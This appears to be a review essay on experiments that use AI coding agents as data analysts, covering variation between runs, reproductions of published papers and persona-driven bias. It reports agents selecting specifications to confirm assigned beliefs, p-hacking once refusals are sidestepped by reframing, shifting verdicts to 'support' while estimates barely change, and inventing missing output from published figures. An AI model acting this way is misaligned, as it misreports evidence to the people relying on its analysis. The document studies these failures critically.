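The instructions fixed the regression and its variables, so most of the differences came from how the scripts prepared the data. Some scripts sorted the records differently, which changed which appointment counted as a person's first. Some kept records with no department name while others dropped them, and some skipped whole files. Few published reports would mention these details.

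Cui and Alexander advise running any such analysis several times, with models from at least two providers, and looking at the spread of results. Their evidence covers only one task on one dataset. The models also wrote their code in a single pass, while current agents run their code, look at the output and try again.

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, gave 150 Claude Code agents, 100 running Sonnet 4.6 and 50 running Opus 4.6, ten years of trading records for SPY, a fund that tracks the US stock market. One of the six questions was whether daily trading volume had changed. Ninety agents chose to measure volume in dollars and found growth of about 6% a year. The other sixty counted shares and found a decline of about 5% a year. Both results are correct because the price of a share rose steeply over the decade. Within each group, the middle half of the estimates spanned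 no more than a quarter of a percentage point.

As in the red-card experiment, the agents were answering different questions. When Gao and Xiao defined a measure exactly, as they did for the gap between the best buying and selling prices, all 150 agents found a decline, and the middle half of the estimates spanned 0.43 points. For a related measure of what dealers earn on each trade, even with a definition, the agents still had to decide how much weight to give large trades, and the middle half spanned 5.3 points.

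### Comparison with 164 human teams

Menkveld's finance experiment allows a direct comparison between AI and human analysts. Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI "Errors"*, gave GPT-5.2 the instructions from that experiment and collected 158 complete runs. The six questions ask how features of trading in European stock index futures changed over time. The table shows the estimates in percent per year. The "middle half" columns give the width of the range containing the middle 50% of estimates.

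| Feature of the market | AI median | Human median | AI middle half | Human middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −0.2 | −1.1 | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| Dealers' earnings per trade | −0.2 | 0.0 | 8.4 | 7.5 |
| Clients' share of volume | −3.7 | −3.3 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Dealers' earnings on client trades | −0.8 | 0.1 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Share of client trades using market orders | 0.5 | 0.0 | 4.1 | 0.8 |
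| Clients' trading revenue | 1.0 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 21.4 |

Huang and colleagues describe the AI estimates as generally less spread out than those of the human teams. The middle half of the AI estimates covers a narrower range on only three of the six questions. The contrast is clearer in the tails, because some human teams submitted enormous values. The range between the 10th and 90th percentiles is narrower for the AI estimates on five questions.

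The exception is the share of client trades that use market orders, which execute immediately at the current price. A tenth of the AI runs reported that this share grew by 120% a year or more, which is impossible for long because a share can't exceed 100%. Huang and colleagues also classified every analysis by its main choices and recomputed the estimate for each combination. In these recomputed estimates, the spread of the middle half of the AI runs shrank to zero. The runs had made almost the same recorded choices, so the extreme values probably came from mistakes in the code or the units.

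In the recomputed estimates, the AI and human medians are close on the two simplest questions but differ on market efficiency, where analysts first have to decide what to measure. On that question, the AI median is +3.5% a year and the human median is −4.8%. The gap was much smaller in the submitted estimates, so its size depends partly on how the estimates were recomputed.

Most of the shift comes from how the analysts measured a trend. All 158 AI runs fitted a straight line to the measure over time, as did 36% of the human teams. Another 58% of the human teams averaged the percentage changes from one period to the next, which can give a very wrong trend with daily data. Suppose clients' share of trading alternates daily between 40% and 50%, with no trend. It rises by 25% one day and falls by 20% the next, an average of +2.5% a day. Compounded over 250 trading days, that average gives a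 480-fold increase, while a fitted line would be almost flat.

The habit the AI runs shared therefore avoided a serious bias. Huang and colleagues call any systematic departure from the human results an "AI error", but they don't claim the humans were right, and they expect researchers to welcome this departure.

Another difference may come from the experiment's design. None of the AI runs removed or capped extreme values, while 34% of the human teams did so when analysing market efficiency. The data were confidential, so GPT-5.2 wrote its code from a description of the dataset and had less reason to remove outliers, since it never saw the records. Gao and Xiao's agents could look at their data, and about 15% of them took some step to handle outliers.

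Serafin Grundl compared AI agents and human economists on another set of tasks that involved estimating causal effects. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026), the median estimates were similar, but the human estimates had wider tails. So in both comparisons, except on the market-order question, a single AI run is less likely than a single human team to give an absurd answer.

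### Reanalyses of published papers

In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 the data, the claim and the full paper for 76 of the hundred studies that Aczel's team had reanalysed, and ran it five times on each. For the 69 studies with a usable effect size, the average effect size across runs was within 0.05 of the original in 41%, and the majority conclusion matched the original in 96%. The corresponding figures for Aczel's analysts were 34% and 74%.

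This comparison overstates the AI's advantage. The 96% comes from a majority vote of five runs on each study, while the 74% counts individual human reanalyses. The human figure is 81% when counted study by study on the same 69 studies. Like the human analysts, the model could also see the published results. Holtdirk and colleagues told it not to copy any statistic, but they acknowledge that their setup may have encouraged analyses close to the original one.

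They later expanded the work to 180 studies, and the rate at which the model matched the original results fell to 24% for effect size and 80% for the conclusion. On the studies that Aczel's team had also covered, the rates were still 40% and 95%. This implies that on the added studies the model matched the effect size only about a tenth of the time and the conclusion about two thirds of the time. One likely reason is that Aczel's team had excluded irreproducible results, which made the first set of studies an unusually easy test.

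Holtdirk and colleagues got similar results with GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. Removing the methods section from the paper, or giving the model only the abstract, also made little difference. That might mean the claim and the data guide the model more than the method does. But even the shortest version included the claim and the direction of the effect, so the model always had the original paper's conclusion.

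In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues had AI agents reproduce the results of 48 economics and political science papers without seeing them. A language model extracted a description of each paper's methods, and the agents had to fill in the empty results tables using only that description and the data. The agents used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 or GLM-5 in various coding tools. Depending on the model and tool, 78% to 91% of their regression coefficients had the same sign as the original. Guessing "positive" every time would have matched the sign 68% of the time. The best agent's coefficients fell within the original 95% confidence interval more than 80% of the time.

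Kohler and colleagues then had GPT-5.4 compare the original code with the agents' code to find out why results differed. It attributed the largest share to papers describing their methods incompletely or wrongly, and the next largest to mistakes by the agents. The exact split is uncertain, since GPT-5.4 was also one of the models under test, but some examples are clear. One paper did not say which number stood for Democrats in the data, so one agent guessed 100 and another correctly guessed 200. Picking the number is not an analytic choice, because only one answer is right.

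They also repeated the work on 20 papers, with three runs per agent. The overall accuracy of most tables hardly changed, but about half of the individual coefficients differed between runs by a statistically significant amount. A run that looks like a successful reproduction can therefore contain many numbers that would differ in another run.

### 651 papers written by agents

People chose the questions in all these experiments, but the APE project (Autonomous Policy Evaluation) lets agents choose their own. According to Social Catalyst Lab's *Project APE*, Claude Opus 4.6 generates the ideas, downloads public data, runs the analysis and writes the paper. Other models rank ideas, review drafts and check code, and each paper competes against published research in a tournament. The economist Scott Cunningham collected 651 of these papers, written without human guidance according to Digital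 Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35*, and asked whether the agents p-hack.

Cunningham first reported evidence that they do, but later retracted the claim because rounding had produced the pattern, according to *Scott's Mixtape*, Personal Learnings' index of Cunningham's newsletter. Tests for p-hacking often look for a suspicious cluster of results just past the significance threshold, where an estimate is about 1.96 times its standard error. Rounding can create such a cluster. For example, an estimate of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.01 has a ratio of exactly 2, just past the threshold, but the ratio before rounding could have been anything from 1 (0.015/0.015) to 5 (0.025/0.005).

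Kranz and Pütz (2022), in *Methods Matter*, found the same problem in published economics. When they corrected for rounding in studies that use difference-in-differences, the evidence of p-hacking at the 5% threshold disappeared. This method compares the change in a group affected by a policy with the change in an unaffected group, and most of the APE papers use it too.

The APE papers provide no good evidence that agents select for significance when nobody asks them to, but they don't show that agents avoid it either. The statistics blog Data Colada compares two imaginary literatures in which p-hacking raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 30%, and only one has a cluster of p-values just below 0.05. A cluster appears when analysts lower the p-value through small changes and stop as soon as it falls below 0.05. If each new analysis gives a very different p-value, for example because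 the analyst switches to another outcome, the first significant result can land anywhere below 0.05.

The APE agents also work under some pressure. Reviewers judge their papers, which also compete in a tournament against published papers, and those published papers probably overrepresent significant results. A better test would give agents data with a known answer and examine their complete logs, including the analyses they dropped.

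### Whether AI analysts are independent

The APE papers do share a strong habit of turning to difference-in-differences. In *AI One-Shot Papers*, Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham found that nearly 74% of them mention the method at least three times, compared with about 35% of working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research, a large network of American economists. Goldsmith-Pinkham thinks this is because the method looks mechanical, although using it well takes a lot of judgement.

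Shared habits matter because agreement is persuasive only if the analysts could have made different mistakes. Suppose each analyst's error has the same variance and any two analysts' errors have correlation ρ. The average of *n* analysts is then only as precise as the average of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, the average of 150 analysts is about as precise as the average of two independent ones, and adding more analysts will never make it more precise than that.

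Rerunning an agent on the same dataset doesn't reveal ρ, because a mistake that all the runs share moves every estimate in the same direction and leaves the spread unchanged. Tightly clustered estimates may mean that the data clearly support one answer, or that every copy of the model learned the same convention from the same training data. Human analysts also share textbooks and fashions, but in the finance experiment they used several ways of measuring a trend, while all the AI runs used one.

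AI analysts can vary as much as people do. On the immigration data, Alizadeh and colleagues found that their agents were at least as diverse as the human teams. But variety among agents is hard to interpret, because it may come from chance rather than judgement. In Gao and Xiao's experiment, exactly half of the Sonnet agents measured trading volume in dollars and half in shares. They had the same model, instructions and data, and could not see one another's work, so only the randomness in how a model picks its words can explain the split. An agent in the minority has only produced one of the model's less common answers, whereas a human analyst who disagrees with the majority may know something that the others don't, like the team leader in the red-card experiment who questioned the controls for league and club.

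The agents also gave up their choices easily. Gao and Xiao showed them the five reports that AI reviewers had rated highest. Two measured volume in shares, two in dollars and one in number of trades, so together they gave no clear reason to switch. Yet 91% of the agents changed their measure. Of the 90 that had used dollars, 78 moved to shares, while 41 of the 60 that had used shares moved to dollars. Gao and Xiao call this imitation without understanding. The agents may also have taken the top reports as a hint about what the organisers wanted, but either way their original choices were not firm judgements.

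Some disagreement comes from the agents' software rather than their choices. Cunningham also had 15 agents analyse the same Brazilian data with difference-in-differences, three with each of five software packages. According to Personal Learnings, the agents agreed on the main features of the design and differed only in their control variables. The standard deviation of their estimates was 2.4 times the average standard error, and about 77% of the variation came from which package an agent used. That percentage is rough because there were so few runs, but it suggests that the software mattered more than anything the agents decided.

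Repeated runs are therefore useful for finding the range of analyses a model produces and for catching mistakes, but the most common choice should not be assumed to be the right one. Four fifths of the Opus agents measured volume in dollars, which shows a tendency in Opus but does not make dollars the right measure for a particular question.

Using several models, as Cui and Alexander advise, reveals some of the models' habits. To measure market efficiency, 87% of Gao and Xiao's Sonnet agents used one family of measures and all of the Opus agents used another, although Anthropic makes both models. Newer models may also differ, as GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did in Gunsilius and colleagues' reruns, though on different datasets.

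But comparing two models can't reveal a habit they share. All 150 of Gao and Xiao's Claude agents fitted a linear trend, as did all 158 GPT-5.2 runs in the European data. Gao and Xiao's instructions may have encouraged this, since they asked for an average change per year and gave a linear decline as an example. Still, someone who checked Claude's work against GPT's would have had no sign that the way to measure the trend was open to question, although nearly two thirds of the human finance teams had measured it differently.

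## Experiments that push AI analysts towards an answer

Nobody told the AI analysts in the trading experiments which answer to expect, but real users often do, if only by mentioning what they believe. Borjas and Breznau could only report a correlation between human teams' views and their results, because nobody can assign people their views at random. With AI analysts, researchers can keep the data, the question and the model the same and change only the instructions, so any systematic difference in the results is caused by the instructions.

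### Believing a hypothesis and searching for support

For *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran 4,946 analyses of this kind on three datasets. Some agents reanalysed the red-card data. Others used a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to test whether AI tools make programmers slower. The rest used a long-running American election survey to test whether people who watch more television news hold policy opinions that fit their stated ideology more closely. The red-card findings are famous, and in pilot runs some agents recalled them instead of analysing the data. The other two answers are less likely to have been in the models' training data.

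The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 or one of two Qwen3 models from Alibaba. Each had one of five personas, which are descriptions of a role or attitude for the model to adopt. One persona was neutral, one treated the hypothesis as implausible and one treated it as plausible. The other two included instructions to look for support, and the stronger version openly encouraged p-hacking. Every agent had to end with a verdict of "supported" or "not supported", and inconclusive results counted as "not supported".

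AI analysts given the strongest confirmation-seeking persona reached a "supported" verdict more often than those given the sceptical one, by 34 percentage points on the television data and 66 points on the programming data, with the red-card data in between. Merely presenting the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made a modest difference. An AI auditor rejected over half of the runs with the two confirmation-seeking personas, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

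The gap of 34 to 66 points mainly shows how much room these datasets leave for someone determined to find support, and how readily these models will use it. It should not be read as the effect of a user's opinion, because the instructions also changed. The plausible and implausible personas added a short passage to the standard instructions, while the confirmation-seeking personas replaced them altogether and told the agent how to search as well as what to look for. An agent that then searched for support was following its instructions.

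The differences between the datasets are also hard to interpret, because verdicts change more easily when the evidence is close to a threshold. Bertran and colleagues think the gap was wider on some datasets than on others because the underlying effects differed in strength.

On the red-card and programming data, the confirmation-seeking agents reported smaller p-values than the others, as expected if they had searched for small ones. On the television data, the five personas' p-values were hard to tell apart, but their verdicts still differed by 34 points. Some of that difference presumably came from how the agents judged their results.

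Bertran and colleagues point out that the weak effect of belief matches the human experiments, in which analysts' prior views hardly predicted their findings. But Borjas and Breznau's reanalysis suggests that belief has a stronger effect, and so does an experiment in which AI analysts with a stated belief had much more time to act on it.

### A stated belief and a hundred specifications

Miao and colleagues chose four questions on which researchers disagree. Besides immigration and welfare support, they asked whether coffee affects health, whether social media affects teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. For each question they wrote two opposing personas and gave each to 20 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each persona was a short paragraph that stated a belief and ended by telling the agent to analyse the data rigorously. None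 told the agent to p-hack or reach a particular result.

Each agent fitted ten specifications in each of ten rounds. Before each round after the first, it reviewed its earlier results and explained what it would change. After the tenth round, it chose one of its hundred specifications to report. The results below cover only the 137 of 160 reports that passed an independent AI review.

On the immigration question, the two groups of agents reported estimates that differed by 0.020 on average, which means they disagreed by 2 percentage points about how much support for welfare changes when the immigrant share rises by one point. Among 42 human teams with a known stance, the gap was 0.028, so Miao and colleagues say the agents reproduced 72% of the human ideological gap. The other three questions gave the same pattern. Pro-coffee agents found coffee healthier than anti-coffee agents did, and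 agents that believed in an effect of social media or gut bacteria reported larger effects than sceptical agents.

The 72% figure compares human teams and AI agents that were not closely matched. Miao and colleagues labelled a human team "anti-immigration" if it had expressed a strong belief that immigration reduces support for welfare. People can believe that and still favour immigration. The agents' personas combined a view of the evidence with a political position on immigration law. The agents also had to pick one headline result from a hundred, whereas the human teams reported about 21 specifications each. With a different number of rounds or a milder persona, the percentage could easily have been higher or lower.

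The agents look much more extreme than the humans when compared on the Z statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error). The two groups of agents differed by 5.7, and the two groups of human teams by 0.6. If each gap were centred on zero, the typical agent in each group would be almost 3 standard errors from zero, and the two would report significant effects in opposite directions. The typical human team in each group would report no significant effect. So the agents disagreed slightly less than the humans about the size of the effect, but their results looked far more certain.

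Miao and colleagues then repeated the immigration experiment on scrambled data. They shuffled the immigration figures among roughly 107 combinations of country and survey year and left everything else as it was, which breaks any real link between immigration and attitudes. The two groups of agents still differed by 0.008 (p = 0.000001). A single shuffle can leave some association by chance, but both groups had the same shuffled data, so their analytic choices can explain the disagreement and a chance association can't.

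The gap was still two and a half times as large on the real data, probably because the real data offered a wider range of estimates to choose from. The immigrant share is correlated with other differences between countries, so replacing one sample or measure with another can change the estimate a lot. Shuffling removes most of those correlations, which narrows the range of estimates an agent can get. The larger gap doesn't mean that the agents' choices mattered less on the real data, since both groups again had identical data.

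### How the two groups drift apart

Because the agents logged every specification, Miao and colleagues could trace how the disagreement developed. In the first round, opposing personas produced nearly identical average estimates on all four questions. The gap widened steadily over the next nine rounds as the agents explored different kinds of analysis, and widened again when each agent chose one specification to report.

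The two agents that read nearly the same pooled regression in opposite ways show how the drift can begin. The anti-immigration agent accepted as a finding that a one-point rise in the immigrant share was associated with a 0.20-point fall in support for public healthcare, or 0.07 points after controlling for individuals' characteristics. The pro-immigration agent raised a good objection to such estimates, but the anti-immigration agent could also have raised it, so the bias lies in which results prompt an agent to look for problems.

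The pro-immigration agent's remedy, controlling for country and survey year, did not reliably produce a positive estimate. Miao and colleagues pooled 4,392 specifications from both groups and a third group with no stated belief. In this pool, controlling for country made a positive estimate somewhat less likely (odds ratio 0.75). The agent's doubt about its first results gave it a reason to keep looking, but did not produce the answer it favoured.

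The measure of immigration mattered much more. An analyst can use the stock of immigrants, meaning the share of residents born abroad, or the flow, meaning recent arrivals minus departures. After adjustment for the other choices, specifications with a stock measure had far lower odds of a positive estimate (odds ratio 0.11), and those with a flow measure had far higher odds (5.3). The pro-immigration agents used flows more often than the anti-immigration agents did (odds ratio 2.2) and stocks less often (0.62). Across the other choices too, the more a choice favoured positive estimates, the more the pro-immigration agents tended to use it (rank correlation 0.72).

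In a made-up example of how exploration and selection add up, every stock specification gives an estimate of −1 and every flow specification gives +1.

| Stage | Anti-immigration agent | Pro-immigration agent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 5 stock, 5 flow: average 0 | 5 stock, 5 flow: average 0 | 0 |
| Round 10 | 7 stock, 3 flow: average −0.4 | 3 stock, 7 flow: average +0.4 | 0.8 |
| Final report | 1 stock: −1 | 1 flow: +1 | 2.0 |

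Exploration accounts for 0.8 of the gap and selection for the other 1.2. The two agents' results, −1 and +1, are both typical for agents of their kind. Miao and colleagues divided the real gaps in the same way and found that exploration and selection both contributed substantially on all four questions.

The distinction matters for preventing the bias. If the agents in the example had to report the average of their last ten specifications, instead of choosing one, the gap would shrink from 2.0 to 0.8. A gap would remain because the agents' beliefs would already have affected which specifications they produced.

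### Requests that agents refuse and requests they accept

In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, Samuel Asher and colleagues (2026) put more direct pressure on two coding agents. They gave the agents data from four published political science studies that had found no effect or almost none. Over 640 runs, they varied how they presented the research and how hard they pressed for a significant result. Null results suit this test because a large, significant estimate would suggest that the agent had searched for it.

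Balani and Panda (2026) summarise the outcome in *Reporting Under Pressure*. Both agents kept their estimates stable under ordinary instructions and when asked outright for significant results, which they refused to supply on the grounds that doing so was scientific misconduct. When the request was framed differently, the agents stopped refusing and searched systematically through specifications. The estimates grew most in the studies whose designs left the most room for analytic choices.

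Resistance to p-hacking therefore depended on how the request was framed. A refusal shows that the model recognises one description of p-hacking as wrong, but it is weak evidence that the model will refuse when p-hacking is described more respectably. Study design may be a better safeguard than refusals, because a randomised experiment leaves even a willing model with fewer analysis choices to search through.

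Most of these experiments push towards a positive finding. Balani and Panda also pushed away from one, in an experiment where the model analysed no data. They wrote four summaries of invented results: a clear effect, an apparent effect that another variable explained, a convincing null result, and a study too small to settle anything. A language model interpreted each summary under a neutral instruction and under instructions to be strictly honest, harshly critical or eager for significance. It gave 30 responses for each combination of summary and instruction, 480 in all, and another language model compared each response with the correct interpretation.

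Instructions to criticize harshly caused most of the errors about the clear effect. The judge marked 29 of 30 responses to these instructions as factually wrong, compared with none under neutral instructions. The responses cast doubt on the numbers without denying them, for instance by citing the sample size.

In the experiment that pushed for significance, the judge marked all 30 responses on the small study as wrong, even though most had correctly declined to claim an effect. Their mistake was treating an inconclusive study as good evidence of no effect. Across the whole experiment, the judge found only 5 responses that made a result look better than it was.

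The judge's percentages may not be fully reliable. Its instructions reserved the label "tone only" for responses whose conclusion was still correct, but it gave that label to every harshly critical response about the clear effect, including the 29 it had marked as factually wrong. A careful human reviewer might also raise some of the doubts in those responses. Even so, the experiment suggests that a user who asks for a tough review may get unwarranted doubt, and that a model can resist a push for good news and still misstate the evidence.

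### From assigned personas to ordinary users

Persona experiments can show that wording alone changes the results, but not how often this happens in practice, because the experimenters chose the wording. The experiments don't measure what share of users mention a belief or how strongly those users state it. The gaps they report are also between opposite extremes, so a user with a mild opinion should expect a smaller shift than either experiment suggests.

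Bertran and colleagues argue that their personas resemble everyday requests. They say a user who calls a hypothesis plausible, like their plausible persona, will change the results little, while a user who asks for supporting evidence, like their confirmation-seeking personas, may change them a lot. The second comparison is less convincing because few users write instructions as long and detailed as the confirmation-seeking ones. A casual request for supporting evidence may therefore have a much weaker effect.

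Belief made little difference in Bertran's experiment but a large one in Miao's, possibly because their designs differed. Miao's agents had to run a hundred specifications, vary them along seven dimensions and then choose one, and the instructions reminded them of their perspective at the start of every round. Bertran's agents had a fixed estimand and could stop whenever they were satisfied. Miao's first-round results fit this explanation, since the stated beliefs had hardly affected the average estimates by then. But the length of the search can't fully explain the difference. Miao and colleagues found similar gaps when they fixed the estimand, while Alizadeh's agents barely changed their estimates on the same immigration data even when told to look for support. An experiment that kept the belief the same and varied only the number of rounds would help to show how much the length of the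 search matters.

If the length of the search matters, a user who asks for one quick regression has less to worry about than one who leaves an agent to explore a dataset overnight. The second use is becoming more common as agents take on longer tasks.

Being assigned a belief also differs from working for someone who holds one. Miao's personas described the agent itself as a scientist with strong views. A model might act out those views as part of a role, as it would if asked to argue one side of a debate. When an ordinary user states an opinion, the model learns about its reader, and any bias would come from trying to please that reader. Playing a role and pleasing a reader could produce similar results, but reducing one bias might not reduce the other.

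Users can also push an agent towards a result without holding any view about the subject. Gunsilius and colleagues asked agents for a compelling finding in data with no true effects, but gave them no belief to defend. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol were among the agents that often reported significant results anyway. Both are newer than the models in the persona experiments, so better models have not removed the problem. Some agents tried to correct their p-values for the number of tests they had run, but the results were still invalid because the agents had looked at the data before deciding which tests to count.

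Trying to confirm someone else's result can also do harm. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), two agents correctly judged that they could not complete an analysis with the materials they had. When the instructions favoured confirming the published result, both agents instead invented the missing output, partly from numbers in the published paper. Researchers can frame a request this way in good faith, the 2026 paper notes, by describing the result they expect. In its example, the published effect is 0.18 (p = 0.03), but the original code gives 0.12 (p = 0.08). Someone who assumes that the published figure is right will naturally ask for help getting closer to it.

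In one respect, the experiments may make ordinary use look safer than it is, because the experimenters wrote their instructions in advance and then left the agent alone. A real user reads the first answer and, if it is disappointing, may ask for another control variable or a different sample. Gunsilius and colleagues leave such follow-up requests out of their method because they can replay an agent but not the person using it. A user who questions only unwelcome answers would be doing what Miao's pro-immigration agent did with its first regression, and the user's own agent could be unbiased and carry out every request faithfully.

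## Conclusions that change while the estimates do not

An agent under pressure can also keep its estimates much the same and change only its conclusions. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) found this in *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* when they gave AI analysts the immigration data that Breznau and colleagues had given to 73 human teams.

Researchers tested two coding agents, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, 20 times each per set of instructions. In every run, the agent had to write a plan before analysing anything, carry it out as written, and choose one of three verdicts: support, lack of support, or not testable.

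Under the default instructions, Claude Code chose "support" in 2 of 20 runs and Codex in 3. By Alizadeh and colleagues' count, 8 of 72 human teams did the same, which is a similar share. (The 23 supportive conclusions counted earlier include separate ones about the number of immigrants and the change in that number.)

The agents' estimates also stayed within the human range and varied no more than the human ones, although the agents worked differently. A sample of 20 human teams ran 342 models, about 17 each. Codex ran about 18 each time, and Claude Code ran nearly three times as many. Ninety percent of Claude Code's plans included repeating the analysis with one country left out at a time, which none of the sampled teams had planned to do.

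A single run of either agent therefore explored more options than a single human team. But repeated runs of the same agent varied less than the human teams did, so the diversity mentioned earlier holds only within a run. For example, half of Claude Code's runs used the same 13 countries as the published study, compared with a quarter of the human teams.

### From 2 supportive verdicts to 18

Alizadeh and colleagues then told the agents to explore "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policies.

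| | Claude Code, default | Claude Code, told to select | Codex, default | Codex, told to select |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates that were significantly negative | 18.7% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 24.7% |
| Runs with a "support" verdict | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Claude Code's share of significantly negative estimates rose by about 7 points, which could easily be chance with 20 runs, though a modest real shift is also possible. Even after the rise, about three quarters of the estimates in an average run did not show a significant negative effect. Claude Code had changed its methods considerably, including a drop in ordinary linear regression from 60% of its models to 22%. These changes hardly affected the mix of results, yet nearly every run now concluded that the hypothesis was supported.

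This directly shows that a conclusion can be grounded and still unfaithful. The supportive verdicts rested on real negative estimates, but anyone reading only the verdict would not learn that most of the run's estimates failed to show the effect.

Claude Code was following its new instructions, but these conflicted with the standard protocol, which told the agents not to tune their results. Codex mostly resisted the new instructions. There is also some doubt about what the agents read, because Alizadeh and colleagues' methods section describes this condition as an instruction to audit the published null result, which is a rather different request.

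### Whether missing rules explain the change

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute Claude Code's change mainly to "rule avoidance". Under the default instructions, it stated a decision rule in 11 of its 20 plans, such as declaring support only if at least four of six coefficients were significantly negative. When told to select, it stated a rule in only 8 plans. It also stretched its criteria in three runs. In one, it counted p = 0.10 as support, and in another, it declared support because 16 of 18 effects pointed in the expected direction.

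However, the missing rules explain little of the change by themselves. Alizadeh and colleagues report how many runs without a rule ended in support, and subtracting that number from all the runs that ended in support gives the number with a rule.

| Claude Code's plan | Default: "support" verdicts | Told to select: "support" verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| States a decision rule | 0 of 11 | 6 to 8 of 8 |
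| States no decision rule | 2 of 9 | 10 to 12 of 12 |

If the number of plans without a rule had risen from 9 to 12 but each kind of plan had kept its default rate of support, we would expect 12 × 2/9, or about 2.7, supportive verdicts. The actual number was 18, because support became far more common whether or not the plan had a rule.

The Codex runs are further evidence against the explanation. None of Codex's default plans stated a rule, but only 3 of those 20 runs ended in support, so the lack of a rule allows a favourable verdict without making an agent reach one.

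The number of Claude Code's conclusions that quoted a preset rule fell more than the number of plans that contained one. It fell from 10 to 2, so most of the 8 plans with a rule led to a conclusion that never mentioned it. Some of those rules may also have been easy to satisfy. The counts are approximate (Alizadeh and colleagues give 11 default plans with a rule in one place and 12 in another), but no plausible correction would account for the difference between 2.7 and 18.

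### How a decision rule determines the verdict

The survey in the immigration experiment covers six areas of social policy, so an analyst has to turn at least six estimates into one verdict. Here is an invented set of results, in points of support for each extra percentage point of immigrants.

| Policy area | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 to −0.2 |
| Unemployment | −0.7 | −1.3 to −0.1 |
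| Income differences | −0.3 | −0.9 to +0.3 |
| Health care | −0.1 | −0.6 to +0.4 |
| Old age | +0.1 | −0.4 to +0.6 |
| Housing | +0.2 | −0.4 to +0.8 |

Two of the six estimates are negative and significant. The hypothesis is not supported under a four-of-six rule, but it is supported under a rule that requires only one significant negative estimate. It is also supported under a rule that requires four negative estimates regardless of significance, which resembles the count of 16 out of 18.

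The rules differ in how often they would give a wrong verdict. The next table assumes six independent tests. The last column also assumes that immigration reduces support in every area and that each test has a 50% chance of detecting that effect.

| Rule for declaring support | Verdict on the six estimates | Chance of "supported" if there is no effect | Chance of "supported" if the effect is real |
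|---|---|---|---|
| At least four negative and significant | Not supported | Under 0.001% | 34% |
| At least one negative and significant | Supported | 14% | 98% |
| At least four negative | Supported | 34% | Over 99% |

None of these rules is neutral. An analyst using the strict one would almost never report a false effect but would miss a real one two times in three. Because answers from the same people in the same countries are not independent, the actual chances would differ, and the strict rule would be less strict than it looks here. But an analyst who picks the rule after seeing the estimates can conclude either that there is an effect or that there isn't, without changing any of the numbers.

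*Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (Liu, 2026) used simulated data, where the right answer is known, to measure the effect of a rule. The language model agents had to decide whether they could forecast an asset's monthly returns better than its historical average could. In 110 of the datasets, none of the available predictors had any real effect.

With no rule, Claude Opus 5.5 still predicted that it would beat the average in 34% of these datasets, GPT-6.1 Sol in 20% and GPT-6.1 Terra in 41%. Liu then added one sentence telling the agents to predict this only if they would reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5% level, after accounting for every specification they had tried. The rates fell to 3%, 0% and 1%.

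The sentence also made the agents miss more real effects. When Liu included a weak but real predictor, Opus's detection rate fell from 74% to 45% with the sentence added, Sol's from 59% to 6% and Terra's from 71% to 15%. The agents read the sentence before they began, so it may have changed how they searched as well as how they judged the results.

### Human verdicts and estimates

Human analysts' conclusions also depend on more than their estimates. Alizadeh and colleagues report that in the original immigration experiment, the share of a team's tests that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' stated conclusions.

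Teams could reach different conclusions from similar estimates without ignoring their results, because they had no common decision rule and, as Engzell objects, were testing several hypotheses at once. A team that finds an effect on jobs but not on pensions can reasonably say either that the general hypothesis holds or that it fails. The organisers also coded inconclusive support as rejection, which put teams with quite different evidence into the same category.

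Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that Claude Code's verdicts depend much more on its analytic choices than human verdicts do. A few choices explained 60% of the variation in its verdicts, compared with 12% for the human teams. But the 60% may be inflated, because they had only 20 Claude Code runs and 71 human teams, and a statistical model can fit 20 verdicts closely by chance. They had seen this problem with the human teams' estimates, where the share of variation that choices explained rose from 20% to about 81% when they used only 20 teams.

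### Reading p-values as yes or no

People often draw a conclusion from an estimate by checking whether p is below 0.05. McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*, tested whether language models treat this threshold as a line between an effect and no effect. They asked 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic the same questions 100 times each, changing only the p-value.

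In one question, 52% of patients recovered on drug A and 44% on drug B, and the model had to say whether a new patient from the same population was more likely to recover on A. If nothing else is known about the drugs, the probability that A is better is roughly 1 − p/2. That gives 97.55% at p = 0.049 and 97.45% at p = 0.051, so the answer should hardly change. Every ChatGPT version, and most of the other models, changed their answers sharply at p = 0.05. Caution could justify answering "it cannot be determined" at both p-values, but not giving that answer at 0.051 and only rarely at 0.049.

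Another question required no statistical inference. One group of cancer patients had lived 8.2 months on average and another 7.5, and the model had to choose the most accurate summary. Most models did reasonably well when the answer options began by limiting the claim to the people in the study. Without that wording they did considerably worse, and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the answer that the averages were no different in 770 of 3,000 trials. One explanation is that the models overgeneralise, answering about patients in general instead of these patients, and then treat a lack of significance as proof of no difference.

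Reminding the models not to rely on a threshold did not help. McShane and colleagues found similar errors in earlier studies of human researchers, whose writing the models had learned from. They tested these models in 2024, so the results are poor evidence of how often current models make these errors.

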